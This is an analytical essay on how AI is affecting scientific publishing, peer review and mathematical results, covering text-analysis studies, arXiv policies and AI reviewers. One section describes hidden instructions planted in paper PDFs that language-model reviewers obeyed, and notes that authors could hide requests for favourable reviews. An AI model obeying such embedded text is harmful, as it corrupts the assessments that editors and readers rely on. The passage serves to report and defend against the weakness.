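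A better test would judge papers against a fixed standard, regardless of how much space a journal has. Specialists could score a random mix of submissions from 2021 and 2026, all rewritten in the same style so that the prose didn't reveal their dates.

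## What analysis of text and topics shows

Software can compare millions of papers, far more than the few hundred that specialists can read and score. Researchers can therefore use text analysis to look for changes across whole fields, as long as those changes affect what authors write about or how they write it.

### How to look for a break

The obvious approach is to compare papers from before and after ChatGPT's release, but this can easily mislead. Suppose the average paper gains two references every year from 2015 to 2025. Papers from 2023–2025 will then have 11 more references on average than papers from 2015–2022, even though nothing changed when ChatGPT came out. Researchers avoid this mistake by fitting the prior trend and checking whether later years depart from it:

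measure = starting level + b₁ × years since 2015 + b₂ × years since 2022

The last term is zero until 2022. b₁ is the prior trend, and b₂ is how much the yearly change rose or fell afterwards. In the example, b₁ is 2 and b₂ is 0.

Even a clear break could have a cause other than language models. Cokyasar, who projected trends in this way for engineering articles, also tracked four formal words, including "moreover" and "holistic", that are not on published lists of words typical of model output. Their use fell by 16% while words typical of model output became much more common, so a general drift towards formal prose can't explain the increase.

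The break may also come later than 2022. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) examined the discussion sections of nearly 70,000 medical preprints on medRxiv. The share containing an em-dash, which many people take as a sign of AI writing, stayed near 4% through 2023, doubled in 2024 and reached one in five in 2025. If a change in punctuation took over a year to appear, a change in what researchers study should take longer, because many projects last years.

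### Trends in 2.5 million papers

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for abrupt changes over time in the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The computer science, mathematics and physics papers came from arXiv, and the health and life sciences papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers.

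Bekkerman and colleagues tested 14,484 common words and found that about 7% had changed in use. Of these, 796 surged after 2022, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then fell. "Delve" was in the last group, peaking in 2024 and dropping sharply in 2025. On arXiv, use of the top surging words grew by about 130% between 2015 and 2025 in main texts as well as abstracts. Bekkerman and colleagues call the affected vocabulary negligible next to the tens of millions of distinct words in their data, but most of those words must be very rare.

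To measure topics, the team counted how often each paper used terms from a list based on Wikipedia page and section titles. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between pairs of papers, which is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. In the simplest case, where two papers use their shared terms equally often, it is

distance = √(1 − overlap)

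The average distance between 100,000 random pairs of papers from the same field and year measures how varied the field's topics are. It is usually around 0.98, which corresponds to an overlap in terminology of about 4%. For comparison, two papers that share half their terminology are 0.71 apart.

| Field | Yearly change in distance before 2022 (thousandths) | After 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
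| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 | Narrowing slowed |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 | No sign of faster narrowing |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 | No clear change |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 | Narrowing may have sped up |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 | Inconclusive |

Computer science narrowed the most, but it narrowed throughout the decade as researchers concentrated on deep learning and, later, generative AI. The term "large language models" was not among the field's 1,000 most common in 2015 but ranked 21st by 2025.

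The biomedical results are harder to interpret. Both biomedical fields seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but Bekkerman and colleagues found that much of the growing similarity came from standard statements about licences, competing interests and data availability. Most of the apparent narrowing disappeared when they removed 105 such phrases, and they attribute the rest to boilerplate they missed. That is plausible, but their list also includes "study design" and "statistical analysis", so the filter may have hidden some real similarity between studies.

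In health sciences, the filtered data still favoured faster narrowing by about 7 to 1. This evidence disappeared when the team left out 2025, so they advise against reading it as a lasting change. But if the effect of language models is growing, we would expect it to appear first in 2025. The narrowing was also statistically significant when they moved the break to 2023, which they attribute to delays in biomedical publishing. If so, a real change may only just be starting to show.

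The team describe the changes in slope as imperceptible, at about 0.06% of a typical distance. That percentage is small partly because the distances are so close to 1. In life sciences, they could not rule out that by 2025 the average distance had fallen 0.0044 below the earlier trend. At a distance of 0.98, that drop would mean about a fifth more overlap between papers. They acknowledge that three years of data after 2022 can only set an upper limit on how much faster topics might be narrowing.

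Trends in the structure of papers mostly continued too. The share of computer science papers with at least eight standard sections rose from 5% to 30% over the decade, with no obvious jump after 2022. The exception is biomedicine, where by 2025 the average life sciences paper had about 0.9 more figures than the earlier trend implied, and the average health sciences paper about 0.6 more. Researchers may be putting the time they save into larger studies, or they may simply find figures easier to make.

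### Faster growth in paper numbers

Bekkerman and colleagues also counted papers by region. In computer science, the number from Asia grew by about 1,030 papers a year before 2022 and 4,540 a year afterwards. The number from North America grew by about 1,200 a year before 2022 and 3,500 a year afterwards. They associate this acceleration with language models.

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from fitting a straight line to a field that was growing by a percentage each year. A field that grows by 20% a year adds about 2.4 times as many papers a year in 2022–2025 as in 2015–2022, with no change in its growth rate. Asia's figure is well above that, at 4.4 times, but North America's is only a little above it, at 2.9.

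Physics is better evidence of a break in the trend because its paper count had been growing slowly. Growth in Asia more than tripled, and the number of papers from North America, which had been flat, began rising by about 450 a year.

The number of biomedical papers rose sharply in 2023, especially in Asia, but this looks more like a recovery from a slump in 2022 than an effect of AI. The slump probably happened because the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted research, and Asia's totals for 2021 and 2024 fit the earlier growth well. In Europe, the number of health sciences papers stopped growing.

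### More passages that resemble recent work

In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) found a clearer change by comparing passages instead of whole papers. They took 300 papers a year from each of eight fields, including astrophysics, medicine and psychology, and compared each paper with 3,000 from the same field in the previous five years.

That comparison sample needs to stay the same size because the literature is growing. Suppose a paper has a 0.01% chance of containing a passage that resembles one in any given earlier paper. It then has a 26% chance of at least one match among 3,000 earlier papers and a 45% chance among 6,000, although it is no less original.

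The researchers split papers into passages of 160 words and used a language model to represent the meaning of each as a list of numbers. They counted two passages as a match if their meanings were very close and they shared at least six distinctive terms. They excluded pairs of papers with an author in common and pairs of passages that shared five words in a row, so they were looking for similar content rather than copying.

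The share of matched text in the average paper roughly tripled, from 0.43% in 2015 to 2020 to 1.34% in 2025. A quarter of papers in 2025 contained at least one match. Only about 5% of the matched pairs of papers had a detectable citation between them, so authors building openly on earlier work explain very little of the rise. In a second database, the share of matched text nearly doubled. The comparison covered only 3,000 earlier papers, so the share of text that resembles something in the whole recent literature must be higher.

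The rise fits best with a start in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so language models can't have started it. Doron-Arad and Mossel think models may have sped up a convergence that was already happening, but they don't claim to have shown this. Pandemic papers with similar introductions might have contributed to the rise in medicine, but they could hardly explain why matches also rose in astrophysics.

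Passages with similar wording can express different ideas, so the researchers had AI models summarise both passages in each match and judge whether the summaries made essentially the same point. They found 139 such pairs in 2025, compared with an average of 26 a year from 2015 to 2020. But they looked for shared ideas only among passages already matched for similar wording, and the number of matched pairs of papers had more than quadrupled since 2015. If authors have always repeated each other's ideas but now do so in more similar language, this method would find more repeated ideas even if originality had not fallen.

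### AI as a research tool

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period, with 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI methods. Experts who labelled a sample by hand mostly agreed with the model, which identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

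Most of this research has little to do with using AI to write. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that analyse images. The study would count a geologist who used a neural network to classify rocks in 2016 as an AI user, but probably not a chemist who had ChatGPT write a whole manuscript in 2024. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* makes the same distinction and notes that the study found associations, which do not establish causes.

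Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. The team counted anyone with at least one AI paper as a user, which probably inflates the first figure, as in some of the adopter studies. If 1% of papers used AI at random, someone with 10 papers would have about a 10% chance of being counted, and someone with 30 papers a 26% chance. The gap remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but those careers could still have diverged later for reasons unrelated to AI.

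To compare topics, the team used another model to place each paper in an abstract space where papers on similar subjects are close together. They repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each field and measured how far the most distant paper in each sample was from the centre. The typical distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The team suggests that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data.

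Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but their comparison doesn't show that. Papers that share a method often cover a narrower range than papers in general, as papers that use telescopes might. Adding a narrow group of papers to a field doesn't remove its other topics. The range would shrink only if researchers gave up other subjects to work on the ones that suit AI. That may be happening, but showing it would take a different test.

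The researchers also measured how often papers that cite the same study cite each other. The rate was 22% lower when the shared study was AI work than when it was other work. Among ten papers, which form 45 pairs, that would mean 7 pairs linked by a citation instead of 9. The researchers interpret this as crowds of people working on popular topics without engaging with each other. But the papers citing an AI study also covered a slightly wider range of subjects, by 3.46%, and a biologist and a physicist who both cite an AI paper for its method have little reason to cite each other.

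### Why the results seem to clash

The three studies seem to disagree about whether science is becoming more uniform, but they compared different things.

| Study | What it compared | Period | Role of AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Random pairs of papers from the same field and year | 2015–2025 | Looked for a break after language models arrived | Most topic trends continued |
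| Doron-Arad and Mossel | Passages in each paper with 3,000 recent papers | 2015–2025 | Did not measure AI use | More similar passages from 2021 |
| Hao and colleagues | Papers that used AI methods with papers that didn't | 1980–2025 | Mainly machine learning as a research tool | AI papers covered fewer topics |

A field can cover as many topics as ever while its papers repeat each other more, and the average distance between random pairs of papers would barely change. Suppose 250 of a field's 1,000 papers formed 125 pairs of duplicates. Those pairs would be only 0.025% of the 499,500 possible pairs, so even if the distance within each fell from 0.98 to 0, the average would fall by only about 0.00025. That is less than the typical scatter around the trend in Bekkerman and colleagues' data, so their method could easily miss this much duplication.

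Hao and colleagues' result is also compatible with a steady average, because AI papers make up such a small share of the natural sciences.

A large effect on topics could also be mostly absent from data that end in 2025, because they cover only a short period after 2022. Cokyasar cites a survey by the publisher Wiley in which 84% of researchers used AI in their work in August 2025, up from 57% a year earlier. Many papers from 2023 and 2024 must have come from projects that began before their authors used AI, and arXiv submissions grew most steeply after 2024.

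### The monoculture argument

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, gave a reason to expect narrowing before most of these data existed. They compare science to farming, where growing a single crop is efficient but one pest can destroy the whole harvest. Likewise, if AI makes some kinds of research cheaper and faster, scientists may do more of those and neglect questions that are hard to quantify. Similarly, when social scientists moved their studies online, questionnaires became more common than observations of behaviour because they are easier to run on a website.

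Messeri and Crockett also worry that, with so many new findings, scientists may believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. They warn of a period in which "we produce more but understand less".

Hao and colleagues' data fit the first step of this argument, since AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, but other evidence points the opposite way. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that after the release of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on other proteins. In this case, AI moved scientists towards neglected subjects. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites earlier work that linked AI use to more novel research, especially when the AI helped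 to combine existing knowledge. The effect probably depends on whether a tool supplies data that a subject lacked or needs data that only popular subjects have.

Bekkerman and colleagues found little sign of a monoculture, but their topic measure is poorly suited to detecting one. Messeri and Crockett worry mainly that methods and viewpoints will become less varied, and papers on very different topics can use the same method. For example, the formulaic papers based on the NHANES health survey linked many factors to many diseases, so a topic measure would make them look more varied than they were.

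Programmable Mutter offers a version of the argument that fits these papers better. When researchers find a type of study that gets past reviewers, others copy it until it becomes a genre, as survey experiments have in political science. Language models are very good at reproducing genres, so they could multiply such papers. The rise in similar passages that Doron-Arad and Mossel reported is roughly what we'd expect if this were happening, though it began too early for language models to be the only cause.

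The evidence somewhat supports the idea that AI attracts research to questions that suit it, but it doesn't yet show that language models have narrowed science as a whole.

### What text can't show

All these measures are based on what papers contain, which cannot establish whether their findings are true or important. A careful experiment and a fabricated one can be reported with the same terms, sections and number of figures. A language model can also supply technical terms as easily as any other words. This weakens an inference by Bekkerman and colleagues, who found that scientific terms make up a growing share of the average paper's vocabulary and took this as a sign that AI had not diluted the literature.

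Most of the measures are also averages, which don't depend on how much science gets done. If AI doubled both the number of sound results and the number of papers in every subject, the average distance between two papers would stay the same, because the mix of subjects wouldn't have changed. It would also stay the same if all the extra papers were wrong. So the steady trends that Bekkerman and colleagues found aren't evidence against either faster progress or a decline in substance.

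## Reviewer overload and crowding of the literature

More papers could slow science down even if every one of them were sound, because reviewers and readers have limited time. This effect is called congestion. In the earlier example where papers became easier to write, the effort of reviewing and reading the extra papers cancelled out their value.

At a journal, excess submissions can form a queue. Suppose the editors can handle 100 manuscripts a month and authors start sending 120. After a year, 240 manuscripts are waiting, and a new one will sit for more than two months before anyone looks at it. A conference must announce decisions by a fixed date, so its organisers have to find more reviewers, give each of them more papers, or accept fewer or hastier reviews. On a preprint server, the extra work falls on moderators and then on readers.

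### How much work reviewers have

The average workload at a conference is

reviews per reviewer = papers × reviews per paper / reviewers

According to Dudík, the main track of ICML 2026 had 23,918 papers and 17,310 reviewers, who wrote 90,822 reviews. That is 3.8 reviews per paper and 5.2 per reviewer. If each review took five hours, which is only a guess, the reviewers spent about 450,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work. The conference accepted about 27% of its papers, and any of the others that went to another conference needed new reviews.

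If all 76,159 ICML authors had reviewed, each would have had to write only about 1.2 reviews, but many authors are too inexperienced to review. AI could make the resulting shortage of reviewers worse. A newcomer with one paper creates 3.8 reviews' worth of work but may become a reviewer in a few years. An established researcher who uses AI to write four papers instead of two creates twice as much extra work and adds no future reviewer. The recent rise in papers per author is therefore harder for peer review to handle than growth in the number of authors.

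Organisers can still relieve some of the overload by recruiting more reviewers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the committee for AAAI-26, another large AI conference, had over 28,000 members, nearly three times as many as the year before. Submissions only doubled, so the number of papers per committee member fell by about a third. The new members may be less experienced, since a conference that nearly triples its committee in a year can't be very selective. In a survey of ICML's reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them, 36% of those who answered the question did not yet have a PhD. Doctoral students may check an experiment as carefully as anyone, but they have seen less of their field, which makes it harder for them to tell whether an idea is new or important.

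arXiv doesn't organise peer review, but its staff and volunteer moderators still have to screen what comes in. Boboris says that September 2026's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. That is about 300 a day, or more than one for every five papers.

### What overload does to selection

A simple model shows how much worse decisions might get. Treat each reviewer's score as the paper's true quality plus a random error. If k reviewers score a paper, the correlation between their average score and its quality is

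accuracy = 1 / √(1 + N / k)

where N is the variance of the errors divided by the variance in quality among papers. Suppose N is 2, which means that two reviewers' scores for the same paper correlate at only about 0.33. Four reviews then give an accuracy of 0.82, and two give 0.71. Four hurried reviews with twice the error variance also give 0.71. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, the average quality advantage of accepted papers over all submissions shrinks by 13% in either case. That is a real loss, but the conference would still choose far better than a lottery.

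The best evidence on whether growth makes selection more random comes from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In 2021 its organisers had two separate committees review the same 10% of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 23% of these papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process were run again. An experiment at the same conference in 2014 had given similar results, although submissions grew more than fivefold in between. So a conference can grow substantially without its decisions becoming noticeably more random, perhaps because they were already so random. But both experiments took place before ChatGPT, when the number of potential reviewers was growing too, so they don't show what happens when submissions grow faster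 than the number of people who can review them.

Random decisions also add to reviewers' workload because they make it worthwhile to resubmit rejected papers. If acceptance were pure chance at ICML's rate, an author who sent the same weak paper to three such conferences would have a 60% chance of getting it into one of them. Each attempt would require about four more reviews.

### arXiv's restrictions

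In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting literature surveys and position papers, which argue for a point of view, unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. Language models had made such papers especially quick to produce, since the papers need no new results. The rule saves arXiv's moderators work, partly by shifting it to journal and conference reviewers.

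In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI text without checking it. It requires "incontrovertible evidence" before suspending anyone. CERN Courier (2026) gives as examples references to papers that don't exist and a leftover note from the model with instructions to fill in the real numbers. This high threshold protects people who use AI carefully from false accusations, but an author who deletes the note and corrects the references can still post a worthless paper. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv might be unable to police it at scale.

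The cap on submissions followed on 1 October 2026, limiting each person to two new papers a month. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who rely heavily on AI. Times Higher Education reported that total submissions still rose to a record that month. The cap affects only a small number of very prolific people, since it allows 24 papers a year and the average author in Kusumegi and colleagues' preprint study posted about two in 2022. Some of these prolific people can also avoid it. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns.

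The cap may still have slowed growth. Daily submissions rose 1% in October, compared with an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. But submissions also vary with the academic calendar, so one month isn't enough to tell.

### Attention in large fields

Papers that get past reviewers and moderators still have to compete for readers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, asked whether fields that publish more papers replace their leading ones faster. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject, they correlated the ranking of the most-cited papers in one year with the ranking in the next. The closer the correlation is to 1, the less the top papers and their order changed. They also measured the share of citations that went to the top papers and how likely new papers were to join them.

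When a field published more papers, the ranking of its most-cited papers changed less. Citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well cited, and a new paper was less likely to ever become one of them. The few that did tended not to gain readers gradually. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who face too many papers fall back on the work everyone knows. Authors then have to present their ideas in relation to that work, which makes it harder to recognise ideas that really depart from it.

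Someone who reads a random 200 of the 10,000 papers a field publishes each year has a 2% chance of reading any particular new one. If the field publishes 20,000, the chance falls to 1%, but that person will know the field's classics in either case.

Part of the pattern could have more benign explanations. Fields tend to grow as they age, and researchers in an older field might keep citing the same papers because those papers have held up. Authors also cite some famous papers out of habit, long after the field's ideas have changed. The study is therefore better evidence about where citations go than about whether new ideas are failing.

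Chu and Evans studied growth that came before language models, when more papers usually meant more researchers, who were also readers. If AI adds papers without adding readers, each paper should get even less attention than their data would suggest. But the AI adopters in Kusumegi and colleagues' study cited newer and slightly less-cited papers, so the same tools may be both adding papers and helping people search the literature. Chu and Evans give a good reason to expect harm from AI-driven growth, but their results don't show how large it is or whether better search will offset it.

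### Using AI to review papers

One obvious response to reviewer overload is to use AI to review papers as well as write them. Biswas and colleagues describe a system used at AAAI-26 that produced one clearly labelled AI review for each of the 22,977 papers in the full review process. This took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. The system assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance in stages. It could run code to test a calculation and search the web for earlier work, and it then criticised and revised its own draft. The AI reviews supplemented the human reviews and contained no scores or recommendations.

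Authors and committee members rated both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows the largest differences in each direction.

| Aspect of the review | Advantage of AI over human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points people had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
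| Not making technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

These ratings came from people who chose to respond, and authors rated the AI more favourably than committee members did. Only 14% of responding committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The reviews may have been useful mostly as advice to authors and may have made little difference to which papers the conference accepted.

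King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with a stronger set of human reviews. They used 124 manuscripts from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to review papers before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the reviews. Former journal editors also judged a sample without knowing which reviews came from AI. The AI reviews did better on every criterion, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. King and Worthington also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style to check whether the AI judge simply preferred AI prose.

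This is strong evidence that a good model can now give better comments on a manuscript than a good human reviewer. However, the service tells its reviewers to help the author improve the paper and not to dwell on whether it deserves to be in a particular journal. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether following the AI's advice led to better papers.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. In *CMU Paper Reviewer*, scientists judged each point in a review separately, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The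 developers in that project also compared their own tool with two other public reviewing tools. Theirs scored 95.5% for precision, roughly the share of a tool's points that are good, and the other two scored just under 60%. Developers ranking their own tool may be biased, but a gap that large suggests that AI reviewing tools vary widely in quality, which may explain much of the disagreement between studies.

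Human review is also a low standard in some respects. Dudík mentions an experiment at a machine learning conference in which researchers planted a flaw in a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it.

### What happened when reviewers could use AI

ICML 2026 ran a randomised experiment on AI assistance for human reviewers. Under its permissive policy, reviewers could use a language model to understand a paper or polish their comments, but not to judge the paper. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted this policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to one that banned AI altogether.

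Dudík reports almost no difference in outcomes between the two policies. On a scale from 1 to 6, papers averaged 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy. Reviews were about 7% longer where reviewers could use AI.

The experiment compared rules about AI use, though, and many reviewers broke the ban. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under it admitted using a language model. In a sample of reviews, the detection program Pangram classed about 59% as human-written for papers moved to the ban, and 37% for papers under the permissive policy. Because that gap is only about 22 percentage points, any effect of AI on an individual review would appear at roughly a fifth of its true size. A small average effect could also result from large changes in opposite directions. The result is reassuring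 about permissive rules, but it is weak evidence that AI has no influence on reviewers' judgment.

Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use of AI often blamed their workload. About three quarters of the reviewers who used AI said it saved them time, and a similar share said it improved their reviews. AI is already relieving some of the overload, though some of this use breaks the rules. Organisers can't easily tell how much of the effort reviewers still put in goes into judging the paper.

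### Ways to fool an AI reviewer

To catch people who broke the ban, ICML's organisers hid instructions in the PDFs of papers for any language model that read them to include two phrases in its output. They identified 398 offenders who had submitted papers of their own to the conference, and rejected 497 of those papers.

The trap worked because models obeyed instructions in the papers they were meant to assess. An author could hide a request for a favourable review in the same way. Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that such tools can still be deceived. Hidden text may be a temporary problem, since some ICML reviewers said newer models could already get around it, and a conference that runs its own system can strip it out.

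Shared blind spots may be harder to remove. If four people each have an even chance of missing an error, and they work independently, all four will miss it only about 6% of the time. If a model has the same chance of missing the error but repeats its mistake on every run, four runs will still miss it half the time. Many authors will use that model to find and fix real problems before they submit, but others could keep rewriting a weak paper until the model's comments are favourable. Editors would then learn much less from a favourable AI review.

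### Checking a manuscript and judging what matters

Most of this evidence concerns checking a manuscript for problems such as errors, gaps and unclear passages. Editors, funders and readers also have to judge which work matters, since a paper without errors may still not be worth reading. AAAI's respondents complained that the AI had difficulty telling important problems from minor ones, which suggests that it was weaker at judging importance than at checking, even within a single paper.

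*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment about research more directly. Ten AI safety researchers scored AI-written proposals for research in their field, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Models then picked the better proposal in 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did roughly no better than guessing, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

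When the researchers first scored the proposals, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 77% after they discussed their scores in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the confident judgments with a large gap between the two proposals. So experts found it hard to agree on which research was more promising, and the benchmark covers the cases where they found it easiest.

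Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so there is also no proof that the researchers were right, and a model that disagreed with them could in principle have better judgment. But some of the models' failures were plainly errors. Reversing the order of the two proposals, which has nothing to do with their merit, could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The test covered only 92 pairs from one field, so it can't establish much about science in general, but it doesn't support the idea that current models can pick out the important work from many submissions.

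Models do much better when results are easy to measure. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research problems and had them choose which experiments to run, while a separate AI system did the coding. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results using less than half the compute, although the estimate is uncertain. So models can have good judgment about what to try next. But the problems were chosen for them, and a score quickly showed whether each experiment had worked. *TasteVal* did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving, and the importance of a new paper may not become clear for years.

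If AI takes over much of the checking, human reviewers could spend more time judging papers' importance. They are probably still better at this than models, though they often disagree with each other. This would ease the load on peer review but help readers less. Readers could face twice as many papers, with fewer errors, and would still have to decide which to read.

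## Evidence from research results instead of papers

If AI is speeding up science, there should be more results as well as more papers. Results are easiest to count where researchers state questions in advance and outsiders can tell when one has been answered. Mathematics meets both conditions, and it produced most of the famous AI results of 2026.

### Old problems in mathematics and computing

Most of these results come with a proof written as code in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they meant, but they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean for newcomers.

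The shortest of the recent proofs settles the invariant subspace problem. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation over the complex numbers keeps the points of at least one line on that line. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting of quantum physics, similarly keeps some closed subspace within itself, apart from the trivial cases of the zero point and the whole space.

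Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", which constructs an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. An internal model had found the argument on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it, and worked with Claude on the wording. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the Lean proof, which passed three separate checkers. The audit also confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert space, which matters because mathematicians had already solved the problem for more general spaces in the 1980s.

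Two days later OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, without creases. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an unnamed internal model wrote six papers on counterexamples, and Lean accepted a proof that at least one exists. The Lean proof doesn't cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

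The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected spacing. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began in a simpler setting and steered the search towards one where two approaches might combine. By Alpöge's account, Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

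In computing, OpenAI improved on the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and takes about n log n operations for n data points. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms in October that need very slightly fewer operations. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that by late November the company had proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no method of the standard kind can do better. For a million data points, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the formula gives roughly 4.5 times fewer operations. But the formula leaves out constant factors, which could make the new method slower at the sizes engineers use, so someone still has to write efficient code and time it.

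### What people contributed

An expert steered the Riemann proof, but other projects needed much less help. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Willison (2026) notes that the model worked for 60 hours, at an estimated cost of $100,000, and that people mostly just encouraged it to keep going.

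Earlier human ideas mattered more than hours of supervision. Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that OpenAI's lead paper follows a programme that Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich helped to build, and uses a tool they invented. In August, Claude had raised the share of zeros that mathematicians could prove lie on the line predicted by the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says Claude did this by combining two recent lines of work with a paper from 2000.

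AI companies don't always make clear how much their results depend on earlier human research. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood says that very similar ideas were already in the literature but weren't credited. In September, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, compares the agents' 88 hours of work with the human research that came before. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) covers the questions that followed about outside mathematicians' unpublished research.

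None of this makes the results less valuable, since human mathematicians build on each other's work too, but it affects how long the pace can last. If models are mainly finishing work that people had left incomplete, the supply of such work could run down. The invariant subspace proof is a reason to doubt that it will. On 5 November Claude read a construction from a result OpenAI had published in October on a more modest version of the problem, and nine days later it had the full proof. Part of the groundwork for this proof therefore came from AI, though one case can't show how often that will happen.

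### How many papers a breakthrough adds

The number of papers that came with these results has little to do with their importance.

| Problem | What the public received | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture (July 2026) | A 216-character social media post | 0 |
| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | 17 million lines of Lean code | 0 |
| Invariant subspace problem (December 2026) | Five pages and a Lean proof | 1 |
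| Smooth 4D Poincaré conjecture (December 2026) | About 465 pages and a Lean proof | 6 |

The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains that the post in the top row gave a formula that disproved a 1939 conjecture about when certain maps can be reversed. The page count in the bottom row comes from 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, which adds that OpenAI describes the papers as unpolished research material.

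The seven papers equal less than 0.02% of the submissions arXiv received in October 2026. They may not appear in arXiv's totals, because the companies posted them in their own code repositories. Two preprints from 2023 argued that every operator on Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, so a count of papers on that problem would show two with the wrong answer and one with the right one.

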